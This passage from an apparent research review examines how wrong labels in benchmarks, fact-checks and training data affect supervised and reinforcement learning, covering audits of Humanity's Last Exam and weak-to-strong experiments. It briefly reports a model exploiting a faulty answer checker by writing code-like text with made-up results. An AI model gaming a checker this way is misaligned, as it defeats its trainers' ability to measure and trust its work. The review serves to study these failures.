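- Some labels came from an earlier dataset, errors included. Mistakes in a set of school mathematics problems reappear in later benchmarks, sometimes in many variants of the same item.
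- Other items had no single best answer, for example because two options were identical or the answer depended on a convention.

The first two sources are more worrying in a persuasive model, since a model can learn a rule or read an earlier dataset. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a reward model whose scores developers use to train other models, may have done so. It agreed with the detected wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for comparable models. Land and Bikel suggest that its very large training set overlapped with the benchmarks, or that its developers tuned it too closely to them. We can't tell from its answers alone which of these happened, or whether the model learned to predict labels in general or only learned the labels of particular items.

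*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) used the same method in a much smaller audit. It reviewed every statistics question that at most one of its models had answered correctly, and found two wrong answer keys in a 28-question high-school exam. One key listed three sampling methods in the wrong order.

All of these methods miss a labeling error if every model has learned the same mistake, because the item then looks easy and correctly labeled. The old figure for the depth of Lake Orrin would pass such an audit if the models had learned it from old books.

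### The repeated correction of Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of very difficult academic questions, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built with many outside contributors. They offered a bounty for errors and removed those that readers correctly reported. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* dates the final set of 2,500 questions to April 3, 2025.

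In July 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI systems for searching scientific literature, reported on its check of the official answers to the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It used its own literature-search system and outside experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully.

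Ríos traces the high rate to how the questions were selected, because the benchmark was meant to contain questions that the best models failed. Suppose contributors send in 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong answer key, and models correctly answer 80% of the other 950. If the organizers keep only the questions that models "fail", they keep 190 sound questions and nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, since a correct answer to a faulty question doesn't match the key. The error rate rises from 5% to about 21%. A trainer who picks out claims that models get "wrong", so that there is something left to teach, would collect mislabeled claims in the same way.

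In response, the benchmark's makers did their own check of questions in biology, chemistry and health and found an error rate of 18%. The rate rose to 25% when a single dissenting expert was enough to count a question as wrong. Part of the gap between their estimate and FutureHouse's may therefore come from the rule for counting errors rather than from the questions themselves.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 items in the benchmark for *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts judged each question and answer, several models attempted each question eight times, and experts at the company made the final decision. They passed 668 items unchanged, repaired another 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Nearly three quarters of the items therefore did not pass as written, but not all of those had false answers, because many repairs changed only the wording or the accompanying explanation.

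On the items whose question or answer Zhai and colleagues changed, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 14% to 52%. Other models improved by similar amounts. This is good evidence that many of the old labels were wrong, though perhaps slightly weaker than it looks, because models also helped find and repair the errors. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the errors are systematic rather than uniform noise, and the type of error does vary a lot by subject. But this doesn't show that a model could predict the wrong answers, and the low scores on the old labels suggest that these models mostly couldn't.

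One of the repaired items shows that it can be hard to tell a wrong answer from a disputed one. The item is about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and a second accepts or rejects it. The task is to give the share of the draft that should be accepted when both are the same model. The original key gave a share below 1, because the two runs round their numbers differently on real hardware. The corrected answer is exactly 1, which is right in theory, but an engineer who measured the share might still agree with the original key.

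The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the questions are split evenly between reasoning and knowledge, and the makers cleaned them up with help from research communities. Artificial Analysis now uses this version in its overall index of model ability. Refining the benchmark, which nearly every major developer reports, took more than a year of bounties and audits. Few training sets get this much attention, and auditors have found many wrong reference answers in some that look easy to check, such as the BIRD set of database queries.

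### Verdicts on public claims

A trainer who wants labeled claims about politics, health or current events would probably start with professional fact-checkers. How often fact-checkers agree depends on which claims are compared. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) matched 749 claims that both Snopes and PolitiFact had checked and, after adjusting for small differences between the two rating scales, found only one conflicting verdict.

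*Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker column on statements by politicians. The two rarely examined the same statement. When they did, they agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on statements in between, such as those rated "Half True" or "Mostly False".

These findings are compatible because claims that two organizations both pick up are often viral rumors that are plainly false, while politicians tend to say things that are partly right. A trainer has to be most careful with claims in the middle of the scale, where the experts agree least. The reward for belief change needs a label of $+1$ or $-1$, so somebody must decide whether "Half True" counts as true.

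Fact-checkers also disagree about whole articles. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (2021), Allen, Arechar and colleagues had three professional fact-checkers research 207 news articles that Facebook's systems had flagged for checking. The fact-checkers' accuracy ratings had an average correlation of 0.62, which is substantial but far lower than we would expect if every article had an obvious verdict.

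### Labels that stop being right

Experts can also agree completely and later change their minds. The best counts of this come from medicine. *A Decade of Reversal* (Prasad, Vandross et al., 2013) reviewed the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2001 to 2010 and found 363 articles that tested an established medical practice. The new evidence contradicted the practice in 146 of them (40%), confirmed it in 138, and was inconclusive in the rest. One of the contradicted practices was arthroscopic surgery for osteoarthritis of the knee, which did no better than a sham operation in a 2002 trial.

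*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals reveals 396 medical reversals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) extended the search to more than 3,000 randomized trials in three leading journals. The two counts show that the medical profession once supported hundreds of treatments that later trials contradicted, and a careful labeler at the time would have marked those treatments "effective". They don't show that 40% of medicine is wrong, because researchers are more likely to test practices they already doubt and journals are more likely to publish surprising results.

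In these cases the facts had not changed. This kind of knee surgery was no better than a sham in 1995 either, so a label from that year was wrong from the start, although nobody could have been expected to know it. In the case of the new dam at Lake Orrin, the label was right until the water fell. A trainer can fix the lake label by adding a date to the claim ("in 2010, the lake was more than 200 meters deep"), but adding a date would not correct the surgery label.

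Fact-checks are revised in the same way. In September 2020, the virologist Li-Meng Yan said on Fox News that the coronavirus had been made in a laboratory in Wuhan. PolitiFact gave the claim its lowest rating, "Pants on Fire". On May 17, 2021, it removed the verdict from its database. PolitiFact explained in an editor's note that its sources in 2020 had included researchers who said the virus could not have been manipulated, and that this was now more widely disputed. It now called the claim "unsupported by evidence and in dispute".

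The revision did not change the claim from false to true. Under the second verdict, a listener should be doubtful but not certain, and a label that can only be $+1$ or $-1$ cannot represent that.

### Four kinds of error

The errors in these audits differ in what a model could learn from them and in what it would take to remove them.

| Kind of error | Example | Do more labelers help? | Can a model learn to predict the label? |
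|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Sampling methods listed in the wrong order in an exam key | Yes, if they work separately | No, except by memorizing the item |
| Systematic | An automatic judge that favors long answers | No, if they share the rule or source | Yes |
| Outdated | The 2020 verdict on the laboratory claim | Only if they label again later | Yes, from texts of the period |
| No single answer | A law question that names no country | They split, or follow a convention | Partly, by learning the convention |

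Outdated labels are systematic errors too, but they deserve their own row because time can expose them, whereas a shared misconception may last indefinitely.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, provide a way to see why these kinds behave so differently. They treat labeling as a measurement, like a survey answer or a test score. When labeler $i$ judges claim $j$ on occasion $t$, the result is

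$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

where $\mu_j$ is the true label. The other terms are errors. The last one, $\sigma_{ijt}$, covers passing causes such as tiredness. A labeler who knows perfectly well that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth may still click the wrong button once. Such errors mostly cancel out over repeated labels.

The term $\rho_i$ is specific to the labeler. Someone with little medical knowledge might reject a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures every time it comes up. Other labelers can outvote this person, but if one labeler handles all the medical claims, their error becomes a pattern in the dataset. The term $\beta_j$ is specific to the claim and affects everyone who labels it. Ambiguous wording is one cause. The copied survey of Lake Orrin is another, because it misleads every labeler who looks up that claim.

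For questions without a single answer, Chew and colleagues replace the common truth $\mu_j$ with one for each labeler, $\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij}$. Two people can consistently apply different standards of what counts as offensive without either making a mistake. Averaging their labels then measures how common each standard is among the labelers. The model has no separate term for outdated labels, since $\mu_j$ is not indexed by time.

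Chew and colleagues tested the scheme on 500 items in which four people had judged whether one sentence follows from another. The odds of an error were about nine times higher for ambiguous items, but this estimate is somewhat uncertain because the researchers identified those items from the pattern of the labels. Differences between labelers and between occasions had smaller effects.

In this test, an error was a departure from the consensus label, so a mistake that all four people made counted as the truth. This definition is reasonable when no better answer is available, and most studies of labeling use it. But it doesn't measure the error that everyone shares, which is the part of $\beta_j$ that matters most for a persuader.

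### When agreement is good evidence

None of this makes consensus a bad guide in general. The classic argument in its favor is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that each of $n$ labelers, with $n$ odd, is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The majority is then right with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

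If eleven labelers judge independently and are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 92% of the time. Its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

Real groups can show some of this effect. Allen and colleagues also asked ordinary Americans to rate the same 207 articles from the headline and opening sentence alone. The average rating of a small group, balanced between Democrats and Republicans, correlated with the professionals' average about as well as the professionals' ratings did with one another.

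The theorem depends heavily on the labelers making independent errors. If all eleven labelers consult the same book, they all make the same errors, and the majority is right 70% of the time, just like a single labeler. If they all copy one book half of the time and work independently otherwise, the majority is right about 81% of the time.

The theorem also implies that when $p$ is below one half, a majority vote is less likely to be right than a single labeler. If a popular misconception leaves each labeler with only a 40% chance of being right, a majority of eleven is right about 25% of the time, even if they work independently, and adding labelers lowers that figure. As with error rates, a good average over the whole dataset can hide such claims.

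A unanimous vote is much stronger evidence when the labelers worked independently. If eleven independent labelers, each right 70% of the time, all mark a claim "true", the odds in its favor grow by a factor of about 11,000. If all eleven rely on the same book, and so are right or wrong together, the factor is only 2.3. The stored labels are identical in both cases, so the trainer can't tell which case applies without also recording each labeler's sources.

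## When does supervised training copy the errors in its labels?

A wrong label does lasting damage only if a model learns from it. This is simplest to study in supervised training, where a trainer gives the model a question and its recorded answer, then adjusts the model to make that answer more likely. Supervised training involves no listener to persuade, so the effect of the labels is easier to isolate. The most useful experiments keep the number of wrong labels fixed and change only which labels are wrong.

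### Weak supervisors and strong students

When Burns and colleagues trained strong models on the labels of weaker ones, they began by fine-tuning a small model on correct labels, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. This small model, the supervisor, then labeled new examples, and a larger model, the student, learned from those labels. They also fine-tuned a copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find out how well the student could have done. The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the three accuracies:

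$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

The ceiling is the accuracy of the copy trained on correct labels. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it reached the ceiling despite the wrong labels.

With GPT-4 as the student and a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2, the performance gap recovered (PGR) was typically about 0.5 on 22 yes-or-no language tasks. It was only about 0.1 for predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. On chess puzzles it ranged from near 0 to above 0.4, and it was lowest when the student was much larger than the supervisor.

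A low PGR could mean that the student copied its supervisor's errors or that it made new ones. To tell these apart, Burns and colleagues also measured agreement, the share of test questions on which student and supervisor give the same answer. Let $w$ be the supervisor's accuracy, $c$ the agreement on questions that the supervisor gets right, and $k$ the agreement on questions that it gets wrong. On yes-or-no questions,

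$$\text{agreement} = wc + (1-w)k, \qquad \text{student accuracy} = wc + (1-w)(1-k)$$

Suppose the supervisor is right 70% of the time, and the student agrees with 95% of the supervisor's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Agreement is 84.5% and the student's accuracy is 78.5%. With a ceiling of 90%, the PGR is about 0.43. If the student never copied an error, $k$ would be 0 and agreement could not exceed the supervisor's accuracy of 70%. In the experiments, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the students must have copied some errors.

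### Same error rate, different errors

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues describe a student that could copy all of its supervisor's answers, including the wrong ones. They ran SciQ, a set of science questions, through a mid-sized language model and recorded its internal activations. The supervisor and the student were both linear classifiers, which multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results. The supervisor used only some of the activations and the student used all of them, so the student could match the supervisor exactly by giving the extra activations a weight of zero. The supervisor learned from 10,000 correctly labeled examples and then labeled another 13,000 for the student.

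The student barely improved on this supervisor, and it agreed with the supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right. Burns and colleagues then randomly flipped correct labels until the full set was as inaccurate as the supervisor's. A student trained on these labels became far more accurate than the labels were.

A third version combined the two kinds of error by adding random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 activations. The student was about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips. It had filtered out the random errors and kept the ones it could predict. In the example of 1,000 claims, a model would do the same if it ignored the thirty random slips but learned the twenty wrong lake depths.

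Burns and colleagues also made several sets of wrong labels for their language tasks, each with the same error rate as a real supervisor. They flipped labels at random in one set, and flipped the labels of the longest or the shortest prompts in others. In further sets, they flipped the labels that the ceiling model was least sure of, or those it most confidently got right. The PGR varied widely between these sets.

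Flipping the labels on the longest prompts closely resembles the case of the lakes, because every label in the group is wrong and a model can recognize the group without knowing anything about the subject. Students began to copy these errors much sooner than they copied a real supervisor's errors. When the flips were random, students often kept getting more accurate throughout training.

In the most extreme test, every prompt ended with a sentence stating the supervisor's label, so the model needed no knowledge to copy it. The average performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks.

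In theory, too, a student tends to inherit the errors it can represent and filter out the rest. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, construct two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, trained a model to sort short texts into named categories, such as the department that should handle a support ticket. They replaced 20% of the training labels with wrong ones. Random replacements lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points. Always replacing a category with the one that models most often confuse it with lowered accuracy by 7.4 points, nearly as much as the 8.7 points lost with 40% random errors. About four in five labels in every category were still correct, so patterned errors can evidently do extra damage well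 before they outnumber the correct labels. However, these figures come from single runs, and a language model wrote and labeled all the texts.

### Whether the problem shrinks as models grow

Burns and colleagues found, however, that larger students agreed with the supervisor's errors less often than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to fit the same labels. If this were true of label errors in general, progress in AI would gradually solve the problem without any effort from trainers.

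There are several reasons to doubt that it is. First, the researchers themselves caution that human errors may be far easier for a model to imitate than a small model's errors, a concern they call imitation saliency. The experiment that put the verdict in the prompt deliberately exaggerated this problem, and it removed almost all of the benefit of having a strong student.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also warns of pretraining leakage. Its student models had probably met many of the benchmark topics in pretraining, along with good answers, so the flawed labels only had to bring out existing knowledge. An image experiment partly addressed this problem. AlexNet, an early image classifier, labeled photographs to train a much better vision model whose pretraining had used no category labels. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time and the student 64.2%, while the same model trained on correct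 labels reached 74.9%. The student therefore recovered about 42% of the gap (a PGR of 0.42). This shows that students can outperform their supervisors without having seen the answers in pretraining, provided that they have a better source of information than the labels.

Greater size does not help everywhere, either. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compared several kinds of corrupted training data and found that noise hurt smaller models more on two types of task but hurt larger models more on question answering. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), Shi, Cheng and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on school mathematics problems labelled by the 8-billion-parameter version, and the performance gap recovered (PGR) was only 0.07. That figure is imprecise, because their reported numbers imply that supervisor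 and ceiling were only about 5.6 points apart, and the test of 1,319 problems has a sampling error of roughly 1.2 points. In their three other combinations of models and tasks, the PGR was between 0.36 and 0.66.

The broadest replication on open models, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), explains some of this variation. It covers 12 pairs of supervisor and student models, trained on 15 of the original language tasks. The students averaged 82.5% accuracy, compared with 79.2% for the supervisors and 86.3% for models trained on correct labels, so they recovered a little under half of the gap. On questions that the supervisor got wrong and the model trained on correct labels got right, the student was right 72% of the time. Because the tasks had yes-or-no answers, the student gave the supervisor's wrong answer on the other 28%.

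Goel and colleagues found that student models gained less from training when they and their supervisors already made similar mistakes. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but −0.35 after adjusting for differences in accuracy. They also compared 130 language models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. A developer who uses one advanced model to label claims for another may therefore get labels with errors that the second model already makes. In that case, training confirms the second model's existing mistakes instead of adding new ones.

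Systematic bias can also stop a student from outperforming its supervisor, however many labels it gets. Suppose an image model has seen cows mostly in pastures and camels mostly in deserts, so it relies partly on the background when it labels new pictures. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) proved for a simplified regression problem that a student with enough labels will outperform such a supervisor if unusual cases, such as cows in deserts, are equally common in both models' data. If the proportions differ, the student may fail to do so even with unlimited labels. Experiments on several image datasets supported this.

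### Errors that people made

Most of these experiments used errors that other models made or that researchers created artificially. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (Chong, Hong and Manning, 2022) used human errors while still controlling how many there were. Its data included tweets in which experts, and later crowd workers, had marked each word's part of speech. Wherever a worker disagreed with the final label, the researchers could put the worker's label into the training data as a human error.

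They did this in three ways:

- Dissenting labels: they replaced final labels with randomly chosen labels from people who disagreed, as if quality control had been poor.
- Dissenting workers: they picked one worker and used all of that person's disagreements, then moved on to another worker until they reached the intended error rate. This imitates gaps in the workers' training.
- Crowd majority: they used the answer that most crowd workers gave where it differed from the experts' answer.

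The last of these is the closest to label consensus, because its wrong labels are the ones most labelers chose. The crowd's majority label differed from the experts' label on about 20% of the words.

Chong and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained language model, DeBERTa, at eight error rates from 0 to 20%, and tested it against both clean labels and labels with the same kind of error as the training data. When the errors were random, or depended only on the correct category, accuracy on the clean test stayed high. It did not hold up as well when the errors were human. With the more challenging kinds, it fell steadily as errors became more common, while the score on the flawed test appeared to rise, so a developer who had only the flawed test would have concluded that the model was getting better.

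The model's loss, which is higher for labels it assigned a lower probability, suggests why. Random errors had distinctly high losses, whereas the losses on human errors overlapped heavily with those on correct labels. People's mistakes depended on the text, so the model could learn to predict them.

Part-of-speech tagging is partly a matter of convention, so some of the crowd's "errors" may only reflect a different convention from the experts'. DeBERTa is also small by current standards. No published experiment appears to compare human and random errors, at equal rates, on a current large model. This is a serious gap, because a persuasive model trained on labeled facts would be large and would learn from human errors.

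Label errors that depend on an example's content can do more or less damage than random ones. In *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise*, Gu, Masotto and colleagues (2021) trained a pool of models to act as imperfect labelers, which made mistakes mostly on difficult images. The resulting labels were somewhat closer to real human labels than randomly flipped labels were. At equal error rates, the models' errors did more damage than random flips on tasks with two categories, but usually less on a task with 100 categories.

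Gu and colleagues' explanation is that with 100 categories, a labeler tends to confuse similar ones, such as two kinds of mammal, so the student still learns that the picture shows a mammal. With two categories, the mistakes fall on the borderline cases that the student most needs to learn where the boundary is. A true-or-false claim has two categories, so the less favorable result is probably the relevant one for a persuader. Pretraining on ordinary photographs made their students more robust to wrong labels on other photographs but not on medical scans, which suggests that pretraining gives little protection on subjects far from those it covered.

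### Early learning and later memorization

In many of these experiments, the student learns the right rule before it picks up the errors. We can see why from the usual loss for yes-or-no questions. If the model gives a claim probability $p$ of being "true", training on one example raises the model's score for "true" in proportion to $1-p$ if the label is "true", and lowers it in proportion to $p$ if the label is "false".

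Take 100 true claims that the model can't yet tell apart, 90 of them labeled "true" and 10 labeled "false" by mistake. The total push is

$$90\,(1-p) - 10\,p = 90 - 100\,p$$

When the model gives the right answer a probability of $p = 0.5$, the 90 correct labels push $p$ up with a total force of 45, and the ten wrong labels push it down with a total force of 5. These forces balance at $p = 0.9$, where the model gives the right answer for all 100 claims. At that point, though, each wrong label pushes nine times as hard as each correct one, and the model can reduce the loss by using any feature that separates the ten mislabeled claims from the others.

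If the ten errors are random, only the details of each claim distinguish them from correctly labeled claims, so the model has to memorize them one at a time, which usually takes many passes through the data. If all ten claims come from the same old survey, a single feature distinguishes them, and their training updates on that feature add up. The model can then learn the error quickly and will apply it to lakes outside the training data.

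This distinction fits what Burns and colleagues observed. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before it had gone through the data once. It had not seen any example twice, so it must have been learning something general about how the supervisor answered rather than memorizing repeated examples. They point out that a student with unlimited data and no restraint should eventually imitate its supervisor perfectly, with a PGR of zero. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) similarly argues that a resource shared by the two stages of training must be limited enough to keep out the supervisor's errors, but not so limited that the student can't learn the task.

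*Learning under noisy supervision is governed by a feedback–truth gap* (Schonfeld and Wisnia, 2026) is mainly about memorization. Schonfeld and Wisnia trained small networks on 30 tabular datasets, with three error rates, three noise configurations and ten repetitions of each, for 2,700 runs in total. For these networks, they defined the feedback-truth gap as accuracy on the training labels minus accuracy on held-out labels. In more detailed tests on five datasets with 40% random errors, a gap appeared in over 90% of cases. It grew during training and disappeared when there were no wrong labels. Networks with larger gaps were less accurate on held-out data.

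They call the gap inevitable, based on a model in which one part of a learner follows feedback at a fast rate $\alpha_{\text{fast}}$ and another follows the truth at a slower rate $\alpha_{\text{slow}}$. After the world changes by an amount $\Delta$, the gap at time $t$ is

$$\text{gap}(t) = \Delta\left(e^{-\alpha_{\text{slow}}t} - e^{-\alpha_{\text{fast}}t}\right)$$

This is positive whenever the two rates differ, but the model assumes that they do. The formula also predicts that the gap will fade, as it did for 292 people learning which of two options was currently rewarded. In ordinary networks the gap persisted, so something else, presumably memorization, must sustain it.

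The measure also detects label-tracking poorly. In the example of 1,000 claims, the label-tracker scores equally well on the training labels and on held-out labels with the same kinds of error, so its gap is zero even though it has learned all twenty wrong lake depths. With clean held-out labels, the gap would be slightly negative. On a set of images with real human labeling errors, even the link between the gap's overall size and accuracy was weaker, and when the gap first appeared was more informative. Schonfeld and Wisnia tested no language models.

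If a model learns the right rule first and the errors later, the trainer can stop training in between, but needs a way to tell when accuracy has peaked. For random errors, held-out labels with the same error rate are good enough, because the errors lower the expected score without changing which version of the model scores best. For systematic errors, the score on held-out labels with the same errors keeps rising while the model learns the mistakes, as it did in Chong and colleagues' flawed tests, so the trainer needs clean labels to detect the decline in accuracy.

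Burns and colleagues estimated how much the stopping point matters by choosing it with correct labels, which they regard as cheating because a real trainer would not have them. On the language tasks, this raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points compared with training to the end, and by about 10 points compared with using the supervisor's labels to decide when to stop. A small sample of correct labels may not be enough to find the right stopping point. In the example, re-checking 100 random claims would catch only about two of the mislabeled lakes.

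They also tried a method that needs no clean labels. It adds a term to the loss, the auxiliary confidence loss, that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers even when they contradict the supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, mainly because the student copied fewer errors. The method did slightly worse than ordinary training when the student was not much stronger than the supervisor. When the prompt contained the supervisor's verdict, the average PGR was only 0.05, so the method may fail where errors are easiest to copy.

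A student that has copied its supervisor's errors may still have the information it needs to avoid them. On a subset of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train a linear classifier on the student's internal activations. The classifier was right 72% of the time before the student was fine-tuned, and 78% of the time after the student was fine-tuned on the supervisor's flawed labels. The second figure was noticeably better than the student's own answers and not far below the 82% that fine-tuning on correct labels achieved. Fine-tuning on flawed labels had made the right answers easier to extract from the student's activations, but the researchers needed correct labels to extract them.

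## What do wrong labels do in reinforcement learning?

In supervised training, a wrong label makes the model more likely to give that wrong answer. In reinforcement learning, the model learns only from answers it wrote itself, and the label determines which of them earn a reward. The effect of a wrong label therefore depends on what the model already tends to answer. This is one reason experiments with equal numbers of wrong labels have had very different results.

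### From a stored answer to an update

Most experiments on RLVR use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. For each question the model writes a group of $G$ answers. A checking program gives each answer a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. To get each answer's advantage, the trainer subtracts the group's average reward $\bar{r}$ and divides by $s$, the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

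$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If $k$ of the $G$ answers match the label, each matching answer has an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ and each of the rest has an advantage of $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$. If all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on the model.

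Suppose the question is "How many meters deep is Lake Orrin?" and the model writes eight answers. Five say 212, which is correct, two say 188, and one says 205. The update depends on which label the dataset contains:

| Stored label | Matching answers | Advantage of each match | Advantage of each other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 212 (correct) | 5 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| 221 (typing error) | 0 | none | 0 |
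| 188 (old survey) | 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

The model learns nothing from the eight answers if the label has the typing error. With the label from the old survey, training reinforces the two wrong answers that match it and makes the five correct ones less likely. It also reinforces each match more strongly than it would reinforce a correct answer under the correct label, because matches are rarer in the group. If training continues until all eight answers are 188, the advantages return to zero and the model keeps giving that wrong answer.

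### Active and inactive wrong labels

*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a wrong label inactive if the model never produces it and active if the model sometimes does. Strictly, any probability above zero makes a label active, but how often the model's answers match the label matters more in practice. A group of eight answers contains a match about 8% of the time if each answer has a 1% chance of matching, and about 57% of the time if each has a 10% chance.

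Yang and colleagues compared the two cases by training a 4-billion-parameter model on 800 mathematics problems. They made inactive labels by replacing correct answers with strings the model was unlikely to write, and active ones by using wrong answers the model had just given. Before training, the model averaged 24.8% on six mathematics tests. When 90% of the labels were wrong but inactive, the average rose to 36.2%, so the 80 correct labels were enough for a large improvement. When 90% were wrong and active, the average fell from 24.8% to 21.7%.

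The difference was smaller when half the labels were wrong, with mathematics averages of 36.1% for inactive labels and 35.5% for active ones. The active labels did more harm outside mathematics, where the average on three other tests was 49.1%, compared with 57.2% for inactive labels.

Wrong labels that match popular misconceptions are probably active. This is an inference, since the experiment used the model's own mathematical mistakes. A model trained on many books that give 188 meters will sometimes answer 188 but almost never 221. Errors that labelers share with published text are therefore among the easiest for reinforcement learning to reinforce.

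The distinction is less useful for true-or-false claims, where even a random error, such as a misaligned spreadsheet row, usually produces an active label. Random and systematic errors still differ, as in supervised training, in whether the updates from different claims add up to something general.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when errors follow a general pattern. The researchers trained models to add decimal numbers and put errors into the program that checked the answers. Random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. When the program accepted any answer containing the word "python", one model learned to write code-like text with made-up results, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. Gupta and Joshi found that models did not learn to exploit an error of this kind when it occurred only half the time. Similarly,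 arguing for the old figures earns more reward only if most labels in the group of lakes are wrong.

### The dispute over robustness

Some well-known results seem to show that wrong labels hardly matter. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, answer each training problem 64 times. The paper used the most common answer as the label and kept only the problems where it was apparently wrong. Rewarding the model for matching these labels raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 24.1 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct labels.

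These labels were active by design, so the large gain needs an explanation. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so training still reinforced mostly sound reasoning. They also suggest that the model learned from the reward to state its answer in a form the program could read. Under either explanation, the model could have improved without learning any mathematics from the labels.

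Their other experiments make this more plausible. Rewards assigned at random raised accuracy by 21.4 points. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote Python-like code in 65% of its answers, and it was right more often when it did. Training with random or incorrect rewards raised that share to around 90% or more. Models from the Llama and OLMo families mostly gained little from such rewards or got worse. In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping, which limits how far one update can change the model and can amplify habits the model already has. They now warn that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect real improvement in ability.

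*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) examined whether supposedly incorrect labels were actually wrong. In a first sample of 20, eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the answer key, and in other cases the checking program had failed to recognize an equivalent expression. Zhu and Kang then had GPT-5 Pro list all valid answers to each problem, compared the labels with these lists, and checked samples by hand. They removed the 16.4% of the data whose labels were correct or possibly correct, which left 12,769 problems.

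A model trained on the remaining wrong labels scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on clean labels, and 8.5 and 10 points lower on two sets of competition problems. Even when only 10% of the labels were wrong, scores fell by an average of 1.5 points.

The two papers' results differ less than their titles suggest. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on wrong labels scored 5 points lower on MATH-500 than the one trained on correct labels. In Zhu and Kang's, the gap was 9 points, although their training runs also differed in other ways. Their model trained on wrong labels still did better than the untrained one when it had a single attempt at each problem, and about as well as a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Both results suggest that much of the improvement from training doesn't depend on correct labels.

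It is also unclear how much of that improvement is real. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60%, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model, so many of the problems were probably in its training data. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that training should at least beat a few worked examples in the prompt, which require no training.

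Zhu and Kang's model scored up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained model when each had several attempts per problem. A test that allows only one attempt can miss this damage, because training may make a model more consistent while it loses solutions it could previously find.

When they replaced the answers with random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, accuracy dropped well below that of the untrained model. This is hard to fit into the distinction between active and inactive labels, because labels unrelated to the question should mostly be inactive, and so waste training without lowering accuracy. The model may sometimes have matched a label by chance, since small whole numbers are common answers in mathematics. With 16 answers per group, as in this experiment, a single match has an advantage of $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9, whatever reasoning led to it.

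### When the wrong label is the model's own mistake

The average reward in Zhu and Kang's experiment was 149% higher on the wrong labels than on clean ones. A developer watching only the reward would have thought training was going much better on the wrong labels. These labels were answers Qwen2.5-Math-7B had given before training, so the model could earn rewards without changing its answers. Its answers also became less varied, which made it less likely to produce correct ones. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop.

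Some of the difference in reward was there from the start, because the experimenters had chosen labels that the model already tended to produce. The 149% is therefore a poor measure of how much the model learned from the labels. It does show that a high reward can mean the labels agree with the model's existing mistakes.

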